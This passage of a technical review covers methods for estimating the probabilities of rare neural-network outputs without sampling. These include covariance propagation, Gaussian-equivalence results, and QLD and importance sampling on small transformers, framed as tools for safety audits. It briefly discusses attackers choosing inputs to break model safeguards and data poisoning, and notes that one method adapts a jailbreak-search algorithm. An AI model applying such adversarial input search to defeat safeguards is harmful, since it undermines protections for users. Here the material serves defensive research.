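This seems right for photographs of birds, since their statistics don't depend on the model being tested. The argument is weaker where safety matters most. Winer himself makes an exception in a footnote for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples. People who try to break a deployed model's safeguards also choose inputs for their effect on that model. The input distribution then depends on the weights. A prompt that ordinary users would type one time in a billion can become common as soon as somebody publishes it, and samples collected beforehand can't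 be used to predict this.

Text written by other language models is another difficult case, because gradient descent shaped those models' parameters too. Winer's reasoning implies that studying such a source as a black box isn't safe. A developer with the other model's weights could treat the two models as one longer network, but would then have to analyse two trained networks.

Even when nobody has tampered with the data, a very rare kind of input will probably be missing from the samples, so its estimated probability depends on the assumptions used to fit the distribution. Winer accepts that the method needs some prior over possible input distributions. He suggests, for example, a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a covariance that follows a power law, or the result of passing Gaussian noise through a diffusion model (a network that generates images from noise) with independent Gaussian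 weights. The second suggestion again assumes random weights, this time in the network that generates the data.

ARC hasn't developed the proposal much further. Winer says ARC "has spent very little time thinking concretely about these problems", although he now sees them as bounded technical questions.

### The average of $x^2$

Winer's simplest case is a one-dimensional Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Let the variance be 1 and the mean $\mu$, and let the "model" be the function $x^2$, whose true average is $\mu^2+1$. Given $T$ samples, plain averaging computes $x^2$ for each and takes the mean. The alternative is to estimate $\mu$ by the sample mean $\bar x$, and then calculate the average of $x^2$ for a Gaussian with that mean, which is $\bar x^2+1$. Their mean squared errors are

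$$\frac{2+4\mu^2}{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\mu^2}{T}+\frac{3}{T^2}.$$

At $\mu=1$ these are $6/T$ and about $4/T$, so plain averaging needs roughly 50% more samples for the same accuracy. At $\mu=3$ the difference is small, $38/T$ against about $36/T$. At $\mu=0$ it is much larger, with errors of 0.02 and 0.0003 for 100 samples.

All of this gain comes from knowing the variance. If the variance is also unknown, the natural method is to estimate it from the same samples and add it to $\bar x^2$. With the usual estimate (the average squared distance from $\bar x$), the sum equals the plain average of $x^2$, so the gain disappears. For other functions, a fitted Gaussian can still be more accurate than plain averaging, because it uses knowledge of the distribution's shape.

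But the knowledge has to be correct. Suppose that $\mu=1$ and the variance is 1.5, but the estimator assumes it is 1. The true average is 2.5, but the estimator settles on 2, so its squared error never falls below about 0.25. Plain averaging has a squared error of $10.5/T$ and is more accurate from about 23 samples on.

How much an error in the shape of the input distribution matters depends on the quantity being estimated. An exponential distribution with mean 1 also has variance 1, but it is strongly skewed. An estimator that treats it as Gaussian still gets the average of $x^2$ right, because that depends only on the mean and variance. With $T$ samples, its error is about $4/T$, compared with $20/T$ for plain averaging. But it estimates the probability that $x$ exceeds 4 as 0.13%, when the true value is 1.8%, so the estimate is about 14 times too low. Counting how often $x$ exceeds 4 is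 more accurate after about 60 samples. ARC cares most about rare events, and for these a mistake about the tail of the input distribution can outweigh all the gains from analysing the model.

### When a Gaussian substitute works

Many theoretical papers study when real data can be replaced by Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance without changing a model's training or test error. Researchers call this property Gaussian equivalence or Gaussian universality. These papers usually consider a new model trained on the Gaussian data, whereas an estimator is applied to a network that has already been trained. But both the theory and the estimator depend on whether the weighted sums inside the network are close to Gaussian.

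In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) studied two-layer networks with a few hidden neurons, trained on images from generative models. The inputs affect such a network only through a few weighted sums, which are nearly Gaussian unless the weights line up with directions in which the pixels depend strongly on one another. They proved a version of this for one-layer generators and conjectured it for deep ones. Their equations, which use only covariances, matched simulations with deep generators trained on CIFAR-10. However, the labels came from a network with random weights applied to the generator's noise, and training on such labels does little to push the weights toward the non-Gaussian features of the images.

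*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) uses real labels and studies kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs and also describes very wide networks under lazy training. The paper predicts how test error falls with more data, using the covariance of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the target, on several image datasets including ImageNet. It concludes that image data are often "Gaussian enough" for this purpose. The evidence for feature learning is weaker. MLPs learned the polynomials in the order that the theory predicts, but this is a looser test than predicting the error.

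The counterexamples all arise because a classifier puts its weight on the few factors in the input that carry information about the class. If those factors aren't Gaussian within each class, their non-Gaussian part can remain in the weighted sum instead of averaging out. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) models each input as a mixture of independent factors and finds that equivalence holds if the informative ones are Gaussian within each class and can fail if they aren't.

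Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found that Gaussian theory can fail even when the original inputs are Gaussian, the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. They let the number of neurons and of training examples grow with the square of the input dimension. In their simulations, Gaussian theory gave the same predictions for a target spread over all input directions and a target that depended on a single direction. The predictions were right for the first target, but for the second they were right only when the training and test losses were both squared errors. A squared error depends only on means and covariances, as the average of $x^2$ does. The threshold functions that ARC uses for rare events are very different, so success with squared error is weak evidence that Gaussian theory would work for them.

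### What trained networks use

Experiments on deep networks suggest that a Gaussian description of the inputs works early in training but not later. Refinetti and colleagues made a Gaussian copy of CIFAR-10 that matched the mean and covariance of each class, and trained an 18-layer image network (a ResNet18) on it. For about the first 50 training steps, less than a fifth of one pass through the data, this network classified real images as accurately as one trained on real images. After that, the network trained on real images became more accurate. The same pattern appeared when they started from a pretrained network, so random initial weights don't explain it.

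Belrose and colleagues came closer to the estimator's situation by training networks on real images and then changing only the test inputs. Early in training, modern image classifiers did well on Gaussian inputs with the means and covariances of the real classes. Later, their accuracy on these inputs fell, often to below chance. An estimator that relied on such inputs could therefore predict the network's behaviour on them perfectly and still greatly underestimate a good classifier's accuracy on real images. MNIST showed very little of this decline, probably because samples with the right mean and covariance already look like digits. A propagation method that succeeds on MNIST may therefore fail on more complicated images.

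Their explanation starts from a series for the average loss. For a single input variable with mean $\mu$, it reads

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L(x)]=\mathcal L(\mu)+\tfrac12\mathcal L''(\mu)\,\mathbb E[(x-\mu)^2]+\tfrac16\mathcal L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb E[(x-\mu)^3]+\cdots$$

Each term multiplies a property of the data by a property of the network. Belrose and colleagues argue that the later terms start out small, and that training can enlarge them by making the derivatives correlate with the moments. The aligned triples in the previous section had the same effect inside a network.

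In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) treat an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, the amplitudes determine the covariance, while the phases encode what it leaves out, namely edges and other higher-order structure. When Ricci and colleagues combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy bird. A small classifier trained to tell cotton from lace relied on amplitudes first and on phases later.

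Real images make it easier to learn the structure carried by phases, which covariance propagation discards. For uncorrelated inputs of dimension $N$, Ricci and colleagues proved that a single neuron needs on the order of $N^3$ examples to pick up a signal carried only by phases, or about 17 million for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. They also showed that with a power-law spectrum like that of natural images, the number of examples needed can be nearly proportional to $N$. The difficulty of learning from phases is therefore a weaker reason to ignore them when the inputs are real images.

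### Better substitutes

Wen and colleagues handle their own counterexample by keeping a Gaussian for most directions and adding a few non-Gaussian components along the directions that the target depends on. They prove that this gives the correct training and test errors in their setting for a large class of targets. An estimator might do something similar, but it would need the directions that training made important, which the target determines in their model.

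A generative model can capture much more of the data. Refinetti and colleagues also trained their network on images from a diffusion model, and it matched the network trained on real images for about 2,000 steps instead of 50. This fits Winer's suggestion to use a diffusion model as the input distribution. Propagation could then start from the Gaussian noise and treat the generator and the model under study as a single network. But a generator that produces realistic images is itself a trained network, and a diffusion model reuses its weights at every step, like the recurrent networks that ARC expects to be hard.

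## How accurate are propagation methods on networks that have been trained?

Training and real data both undermine the error guarantee for cumulant propagation, but this doesn't tell us how large the errors are in practice. Most of the direct evidence comes from researchers outside ARC who study how much a network's output varies when its input is noisy. They carry means and covariances through the layers, as covariance propagation does, and some have tried this on trained networks. The errors they report are mostly small. But none of them compares the method with sampling at equal compute, and the most precise results concern noise around a single image, which is an easier problem than averaging over all the inputs a network might receive.

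### Noise around one image

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network to recognise MNIST digits. Such a network applies the same few weights at every position in an image, but each convolution is still a matrix multiplication, so propagation works as before. They added Gaussian noise with a randomly generated covariance matrix to a test image and estimated the mean and variance of each of the ten outputs. They repeated this 200 times, each time comparing the estimates with the means and variances computed from 75,000 sampled inputs.

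Averaged over the 200 trials, the ratio of the sampled mean to the estimated mean was between 0.999 and 1.001 for every output. The same ratio for the variance was between 1.001 and 1.009, so the method underestimated the variance by less than 1%. On networks with random weights, it underestimated the variance by 0.7% to 1.6%. Those networks had different shapes and inputs, so the figures don't show that training improved the estimates, but there is no sign that it made them worse.

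The samples served only as the reference, so this did not compare the methods at matched compute. A rough calculation suggests that propagation might estimate the variance more accurately than sampling at equal compute. A variance estimated from $N$ Gaussian samples has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/N}$, so sampling needs about 60,000 runs to get within 0.56%, the propagation method's average error across the ten outputs. Carrying a covariance matrix through a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs takes about as much compute as running that layer $n+m$ times. For an image of 784 pixels, propagation therefore takes as much compute as at least several hundred runs, and probably several thousand, since convolutional layers have many outputs.

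The same calculation isn't possible for the mean, which ARC wants to estimate, because a ratio of means doesn't show how large the error is relative to the spread of the outputs. If the noise barely changes the output, running the network once on the clean image would also give a ratio close to 1, and the published comparison doesn't include that baseline. It does include PL-DNN, an older method that approximates the network more crudely. PL-DNN's variance ratios ranged from 1.38 to 1.73, so the noise was at least large enough to make that method inaccurate.

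### Why small noise helps

Small noise makes the problem easier whether or not the weights are random. For a smooth function $f$ of one Gaussian input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\mathbb E[f(X)] = f(\mu)+\frac{s^2}{2}f''(\mu)+\frac{s^4}{8}f''''(\mu)+\cdots$$

Running the network on $\mu$ alone misses the $s^2$ term, which covariance propagation gets right. Covariance propagation discards the third cumulant of $f(X)$, but that cumulant is only about $3f'(\mu)^2f''(\mu)\,s^4$, so the resulting error in later layers is also of order $s^4$.

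In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) analyze covariance propagation through whole networks, using their exact covariance formula. They prove that when the noise is small, halving its standard deviation divides the method's error by about 16, while the error from treating the network as linear is divided by only about 4. The proof works for any fixed weights, including trained ones, but the error also scales with a constant that depends on the weights and can grow from layer to layer.

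The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, but small noise helps with ReLU too. If a neuron's input has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the corner at zero is five standard deviations away. The neuron therefore almost always passes its input on unchanged, and a Gaussian input stays nearly Gaussian. Only neurons whose inputs lie close to zero cause errors.

Over a whole input distribution, the same neuron may be on for some images and off for others. Accurate estimates around single images don't give an efficient estimate of the overall average. Propagating a small cloud of noise around each of many images and averaging the results can reduce the error due to noise, but not the error from sampling the images. Suppose the noise accounts for 10% of the output's variance and differences between images account for the rest. Removing all the error due to noise then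 reduces the number of images needed by only 10%, while each image takes as much compute as hundreds of ordinary runs.

### Uncertain weights

Kuang and Lin also tested their method on trained networks with random weights and a fixed input. These were Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and average over it to make a prediction. Kuang and Lin trained networks with one hidden layer on 11 small datasets, including one on concrete strength and one on Parkinson's symptoms. They then compared several propagation methods with Monte Carlo predictions from the same networks. Here too, sampling was the reference, and its compute was not compared with that of the propagation methods.

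On the two datasets just mentioned, the exact method came closest to the Monte Carlo predictions. Wright and colleagues' method, which uses the series described earlier for the covariance of two activations, got closer as it kept more terms, up to five, but remained further away than the exact method. Kuang and Lin report a tenfold improvement in KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. When two distributions are close, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so a tenfold improvement means the errors in the mean and variance are about three times smaller.

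Cumulant propagation drops the later terms of that series, and those terms mattered on these small trained networks. However, an average over uncertain weights is a different quantity from an average over inputs.

Ignoring covariances altogether is riskier. The average of $m$ copies of one Gaussian variable has the same variance as a single copy, but a method that treats the copies as independent divides the variance by $m$. Kuang and Lin saw this kind of underestimate in another test, on a wide network with trained weights and small input noise.

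### Averages over a whole distribution

*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René et al., 2022) comes closer to ARC's problem because it averages over the distribution that the network was trained on. Its simplest task has two inputs and four Gaussian clusters of points, centred on the corners of a square at $(\pm0.5,\pm0.5)$, with variance 0.05 in each direction. The network must give clusters at opposite corners the same label and clusters at neighbouring corners different labels.

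Fischer and colleagues propagated the mean and covariance of each cluster separately through ReLU networks, combined the four output Gaussians, and compared the result with a histogram of the networks' actual outputs on 10,000 test points. They averaged the mismatch over 50 networks, for random and for trained weights. The trained networks classified 97.0% of points correctly, against a best possible 97.5%. The mismatch was small and grew mildly with depth for both random and trained weights. It was larger after training, but they call the increase modest.

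This is direct evidence that covariance propagation can stay accurate after training, but the test case is easy. The clusters have a standard deviation of about 0.22, less than half the distance from their centres to the nearest boundary between classes. Within one cluster, many neurons probably stay on or stay off, so the test partly repeats the small-noise case with four clusters instead of one. Fischer and colleagues also knew the four clusters exactly, which nobody does for real data.

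Propagation works less well with a coarser description of the inputs. In another experiment, networks were trained on propagated statistics, with each class described either by its two narrow clusters or by one broad Gaussian. Networks trained either way classified at least 91% of points correctly. When training continued on actual samples, the weights jumped modestly in the networks that had learned from broad Gaussians, but not in those that had learned from narrow clusters.

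For MNIST, Fischer and colleagues used propagation for the training itself. They measured the mean and covariance of the images of each digit, propagated these through a network with 100 neurons per layer and between one and four hidden layers, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent on the estimated loss. Their loss was the squared distance between the output $y$ and a target vector $t$ for the correct digit. Its average depends only on the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the outputs for each class:

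$$\sum_t p(t)\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t+\lVert\mu_t-t\rVert^2\right),$$

where $p(t)$ is the frequency of the class. After training, they tested the weights in an ordinary network on real images.

Networks trained on the real images in the usual way reached about 94% accuracy or more. Those trained on propagated statistics scored 3.3 percentage points lower. To find out why, Fischer and colleagues also trained networks in the usual way on samples from the Gaussian description of each digit, which scored 2.4 points lower than networks trained on real images. So most of the loss came from replacing the images with Gaussians, and about 0.9 points came from propagating means and covariances through the layers.

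These small losses are encouraging, but the activation function was $\phi(z)=z+z^2/2$, which suits the method unusually well. Its average output depends only on the mean and variance of its input:

$$\mathbb E[\phi(Z)]=\mu+\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

This holds for any distribution. The neuron with three dependent signs, on which covariance propagation failed with a ReLU, would cause no error here. Higher cumulants can still affect the covariances passed to the next layer, but they cannot directly affect the mean. Accuracy in classifying digits also doesn't measure the error of the estimate, since a classification is correct whenever the largest output is the right one.

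Propagation methods that leave out higher cumulants can fail completely on tasks that depend on them. Fischer and colleagues tested a task whose two classes have the same mean and covariance and differ only in their third and higher cumulants. Ordinary training reached about 96% accuracy, while training on propagated means and covariances did no better than guessing. Adding the input's third cumulants to the first layer's calculation nearly closed the gap, even though the later layers still used only means and covariances. The networks had four hidden layers and the same quadratic activation function.

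On CIFAR-10, networks trained on propagated statistics classified 37.6% of test images correctly, compared with 34.8% for networks trained on the images themselves. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the first group may have benefited from statistics measured over the full training set, while the second was trained on 100 images at a time. They conclude that fully connected networks mainly use the Gaussian part of such high-dimensional data. But convolutional networks do far better on this dataset. Refinetti and colleagues found that an 18-layer convolutional network soon learns more than it could from a Gaussian copy of the images, so the result may not extend to networks that have learned the task well.

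### What width can do

Width can also make propagation methods more accurate on a trained network, because a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian even if its weights are not random. Fischer and colleagues give conditions for this to hold at large width $N$. The weights should have size about $1/\sqrt N$, the correlations between neurons should be at most of order $1/N$, and different neurons in the next layer should respond to nearly separate parts of the variation in the layer below. The third and higher cumulants are then at most of order $1/\sqrt N$. The weights can move far from their starting values, so the conditions allow feature learning.

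However, these conditions are very strict. At width 100 they require correlations of around 0.01, but two neurons with random weights typically have a correlation of around 0.1. Fischer and colleagues count random networks as satisfying the conditions because the covariance is zero when averaged over the choice of weights, but it is not zero in any one network. Random networks are still close to Gaussian because of the cancellation described earlier. The conditions allow for the worst case, in which nothing cancels, so a trained network that violates them may also be close to Gaussian. Fischer and colleagues point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

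Kuang and Lin give an example with one neuron per layer. The hidden neuron outputs 2 when a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean and variance are both 1. The output neuron outputs $\alpha$ when the hidden value exceeds 3, which never happens, and 0 otherwise. Their method treats the hidden value as Gaussian and so gives it a 2.3% chance of exceeding 3. The estimated average output is therefore $0.023\alpha$ instead of 0, and this error grows without bound as $\alpha$ increases.

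If the hidden value is instead a sum of 100 independent on/off neurons, scaled to have the same mean and variance, the true chance of exceeding 3 is 1.8%, which is close to the Gaussian estimate of 2.3%. If training made all 100 neurons switch on and off together, they would act like a single neuron again, and the estimate would be as wrong as before. When a safety-relevant behaviour depends on one learned switch, a second-order method could therefore predict a rare event that cannot occur, or miss one that can.

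### Mechanistic distillation

ARC's training experiment gives sampling comparable compute, but it compares the trained networks, not the accuracy of the estimates. Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network to imitate a random "teacher", which they call mechanistic distillation. The teacher had width 16 and the student width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers with ReLU activations. The inputs were 16-dimensional standard Gaussian vectors. The loss was the expected squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the 16 outputs.

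To estimate the loss without samples, they treated teacher and student as one network with 24 neurons per hidden layer and no connections between the two parts, and gave both parts the same input. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariance of each pair of corresponding outputs $A$ and $B$, and the loss follows from

$$\mathbb E[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb E[A]-\mathbb E[B])^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

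The estimate is a differentiable function of the student's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. For comparison, the same kind of student was trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, which takes about as many operations per step as descending the estimate. Both methods ran for 256 steps, each with its learning rate tuned to within a factor of 2.

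Mechanistic distillation worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. A student that always output the teacher's average would have a loss equal to the variance of the teacher's outputs, which averaged 0.23. Wu and colleagues infer that both methods taught the student something about how the teacher's output varies with its input. They suggest that mechanistic training may have been less efficient because the estimator has no good guarantee for a partly trained student.

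Another explanation they offer is based on how errors accumulate. A sampled loss is wrong in a different direction at each step, while the mechanistic estimate repeats much the same error. Averaged over 256 steps, independent errors of equal size typically shrink 16-fold, but a constant bias doesn't shrink. If this is right, an estimator could be more accurate than a batch of 36 samples at every step and still train a worse student.

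The small widths may matter too. With 4 hidden layers and $K=2$, the factor $(L/n)^K$ in Wu and colleagues' conjectured error bound is 0.25 at width 8 and about 0.06 at width 16, compared with 0.0002 at width 256. Their algorithms generally did badly on narrow networks, although Wu and colleagues say the $K=2$ version used here is accurate at width 8. Without a measurement of the error before and after training, the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of width.

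Another possible source of error is how the algorithm treats a student neuron that has learned to copy a teacher neuron. Suppose both neurons receive exactly the same input, with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, their outputs are identical and have covariance 0.34. The algorithm treats them as different neurons and keeps only the first term of the covariance series, which gives 0.25. With one hidden layer, a student that copied the teacher perfectly would then have an estimated loss of about half the output variance, although its true loss is zero. Gradient descent on this estimate would also make the copy worse, by shrinking its output weights by about 18% in a typical case.

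A student of width 8 can't copy a teacher of width 16, so the actual error was probably smaller. But the error should grow as the student learns, because learning makes the two networks correlated. Kuang and Lin's exact covariance formula would remove the error in the first hidden layer and probably reduce it in later ones, so repeating the distillation with that formula would show how much the error contributed.

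Training on propagated estimates can sometimes do as well as training on samples. Wright and colleagues trained Bayesian networks this way on nine small datasets and compared the results with training on ten Monte Carlo samples per step. Their method scored better on six datasets, worse on two and the same on one, but many of the differences were small and the comparison did not control for compute. Kuang and Lin warn against reading too much into such scores, because a model can learn parameters that compensate for a wrong formula. Fischer and colleagues' MNIST networks had to work as ordinary networks on real images, so this concern does not apply to them.

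Wu and colleagues expect their current method would not work well for all of training. The MNIST result shows that covariance propagation can train a usable classifier, at least with a quadratic activation function and a squared loss. The distillation experiment used ReLU, which is harder to handle, but its teacher had random weights, so the student had no natural data or meaningful task to learn from.

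### Higher orders on trained weights

These tests track only means and covariances, except that Fischer and colleagues added third cumulants in the first layer. On random networks, the large advantage over sampling comes mostly from tracking cumulants of order three and above, where the faster version of the algorithm applies. Wu and colleagues have published their code, but their accuracy benchmarks use only random weights. An obvious next experiment would be to train MLPs of width 256 on Gaussian inputs, run the code with $K$ from 1 to 4 at several points during training, and compare its squared error with sampling's at matched compute. Because the inputs would be Gaussian, any loss of accuracy would come from the weights alone.

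Some entries to ARC's public contest, which uses random networks, train the estimator rather than the network under study. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an estimator that propagates means, second moments and a compressed record of third cumulants through 32 layers, and adds a learned correction for what it leaves out. A correction learned from random networks would reflect the errors typical of random weights, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for trained networks.

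## Can the rare outputs of small trained language models be estimated from their internals?

Before ARC turned to random MLPs, its researchers tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four methods on small transformers. (Wilson Wu, who led the 2026 paper on random MLPs, is a different researcher.) Methods based on the model's internal activations beat plain sampling, but methods that searched for triggering inputs did better still.

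### The benchmark

The three models have one, two and four layers, and were trained to predict web text and Python code. Given a string of tokens, each model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. In these tests it always outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs one particular, rare token when its inputs come from a specified distribution.

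Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions over inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, including random hexadecimal strings, jumbled English words, jumbled Spanish, and jumbled Python code that always ends in a colon. Apart from a few fixed tokens, they drew the token at each position independently, so the inputs have realistic vocabulary but no grammar. The input distribution is therefore known exactly, which avoids the difficulties with real data, but the inputs are unlike anything a user would type.

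To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, or fewer where there weren't enough tokens in that range.

Each method could run the model roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) times per target. An event with a probability of one in a million turns up in about 6% of samples of that size, so plain sampling nearly always returns zero. Wu and Hilton therefore used the best constant guess, the same for every token, to represent plain sampling. This slightly understates how well sampling does at the top of the probability range, since a one-in-100,000 event turns up in nearly half of such samples.

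For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, they measured the error by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinities, they passed each method's estimates $x$ through a formula $ax^c+b$. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each method and distribution to minimise the loss, using the true probabilities of all the targets except the one being scored.

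### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's first approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to activations or logits from sampled inputs and calculates the probability of the rare output from that distribution. In the simplest version, Gaussian logit difference, they recorded how far the target's logit was below the highest logit on each input, fitted a Gaussian to these gaps, and estimated the probability that the gap would close.

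Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works better. It runs the model on $n$ inputs and records the final activation for each, a list of 512 numbers that the model multiplies by one last matrix to get the logits. QLD then whitens these activations, which means changing coordinates so that all 512 numbers have variance 1 and no two are correlated. In these coordinates, it looks for the shortest vector that would give the target token the largest logit. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most likely of the activations that produce the target.

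QLD splits every recorded activation into $a$, the part along that vector, and $b$, the remainder. It treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, so it can combine the $a$ from one input with the $b$ from any other and compute the fraction of combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be single numbers, and suppose the target wins when $a+b$ is at least 6. Four runs of the model give the pairs $(0,1)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,2)$. The sums are 1, 4, 2 and 5, so the target never wins and plain sampling estimates zero. QLD pairs each of the four values of $a$ with each of the four values of $b$. One of the 16 combinations, $3+3$, reaches 6, so QLD estimates 1/16. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, that is the exact probability.

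With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect a one-in-a-billion event. For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that give the target the highest logit form a single interval, so QLD can sort the values of $a$ once and then count how many fall inside the interval for each $b$, instead of checking every combination.

The gain depends on both parts contributing to the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with independent Gaussians. If an event of probability $p$ occurs when $a+b$ passes a threshold, detecting it takes about $p^{-1/2}$ runs, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If $b$ counts twice as much as $a$, it takes about $p^{-5/9}$ runs, or 100,000. If only $a$ matters, recombining gains nothing and detection takes a billion runs. QLD chooses its direction carefully because $b$ has 511 dimensions and would otherwise usually matter far more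 than $a$.

### When the two parts depend on each other

Recombination can give very inaccurate estimates if the two parts are correlated. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are standard Gaussians and the model outputs the target when their sum exceeds 6. If they are independent, the probability is about 1.1 in 100,000. With a correlation of 0.5 the true probability is 24 times higher, and with a correlation of −0.5 it is about 11,000 times lower. Recombination gives 1.1 in 100,000 in all three cases because it treats the parts as independent.

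Whitening prevents this mistake by making the two parts uncorrelated. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as in the earlier example with random signs. Suppose that $a$ has variance 1.5 and $b$ has variance 0.5 on half the inputs, and the reverse on the other half. Overall, each has variance 1 and their correlation is zero. The sum has variance 2 on every real input, so the true probability is still 1.1 in 100,000. But a quarter of the recombined pairs take both parts from their high-variance halves, which raises the estimate to about 7.2 in 100,000, or about 6.5 times the true value. More samples wouldn't help, because the error comes from assuming that the parts are independent.

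Wu and Hilton found such a limit in practice. When they gave QLD many more samples than its normal budget, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the methods that search for inputs. An uneven split between the two parts should stop mattering with enough samples, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

### Searching for triggering inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution under which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Each sampled input $x$ that produces the rare output counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original distribution and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new one.

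Suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, and each token has a probability of one in 10,000. The target then has a probability of one in 100 million. If the new distribution gives each of these tokens a probability of one half, a quarter of the samples succeed. Each success has a weight of $(0.0001/0.5)^2$, or 4 in 100 million, so the average over all samples is one in 100 million, the target's true probability.

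Wu and Hilton tested two ways of finding a good new distribution. Both use gradients, which show how the target's logit would change if a token changed. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability of tokens that increase this logit, treating each position separately and refining its choices over 256 rounds. It can miss cases where tokens matter only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a language model's safeguards.

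### Results

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size. The table gives the Itakura–Saito loss averaged over the eight distributions, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
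| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

None of the methods was very precise. Wu and Hilton also scored them by the squared error in the logarithm of each estimate, which gives a typical factor by which the estimates were off. On the 4-layer model, this factor was about 14 for the constant guess, about 9 for QLD and about 5 for MHIS.

Results on individual distributions vary a lot around the averages. On the 4-layer model, QLD reduced the loss on English words from 2.70 to 1.57, but on hexadecimal strings only from 2.48 to 2.43. QLD came first in one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish tokens on the 1-layer model. However, it can use the same 65,536 runs for every target, while importance sampling needs new runs for each, so for 256 targets importance sampling needs at least 256 times as many runs.

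QLD's advantage over the constant guess also shrank with depth. QLD removed 32% of the loss on the 1-layer model but only 18% on the 4-layer one. This is weak evidence of a trend because there was only one model at each depth.

Wu and Hilton imposed a crude independence assumption on trained networks and still got useful estimates, which is encouraging for transfer. But QLD is only partly mechanistic. It assumes that the values of $a$ and $b$ in unseen cases resemble the sampled ones, which ARC's rule forbids. It also gets the final activations by running the model rather than by predicting what the trained layers do, so its success is little evidence of whether cumulants can be carried through those layers. When an audience member at a 2025 talk asked in what sense QLD was a white-box method (one that looks inside the model), Hilton replied that the division was "a little bit arbitrary",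 and that he hoped for methods that made much more use of the intermediate layers.

### Scoring without the true probabilities

The ranking also depends on the fitted formula $ax^c+b$. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. The constant $b$ replaces that zero with a plausible small number, fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating an unknown risk would usually have no such probabilities. The fit helps QLD too, because it can remove a consistent bias.

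In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the methods on the same models and distributions. Their loss function stays finite when the estimate is zero, so they didn't need to adjust the estimates first. They found that QLD overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens, and that both importance sampling methods frequently return zero for those tokens. The example with changing variances also gave overestimates, though QLD's could have another cause.

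They also introduced a new activation method based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method fits a distribution to the whitened activations and samples activations from it. It scores each one by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, discards those with low scores and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random, keeping their scores above the current threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold until the target has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round kept a tenth, the estimate after nine rounds would be one in a billion.

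When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method came first on the 1- and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer one. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. QLD might therefore be a reasonable choice for a cautious safety audit. Importance sampling's lead in the original comparison was partly due to the scoring. Parulekar and Liu calculate that noise is too small to explain the differences between methods, though it could account for some of the disagreement, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference samples.

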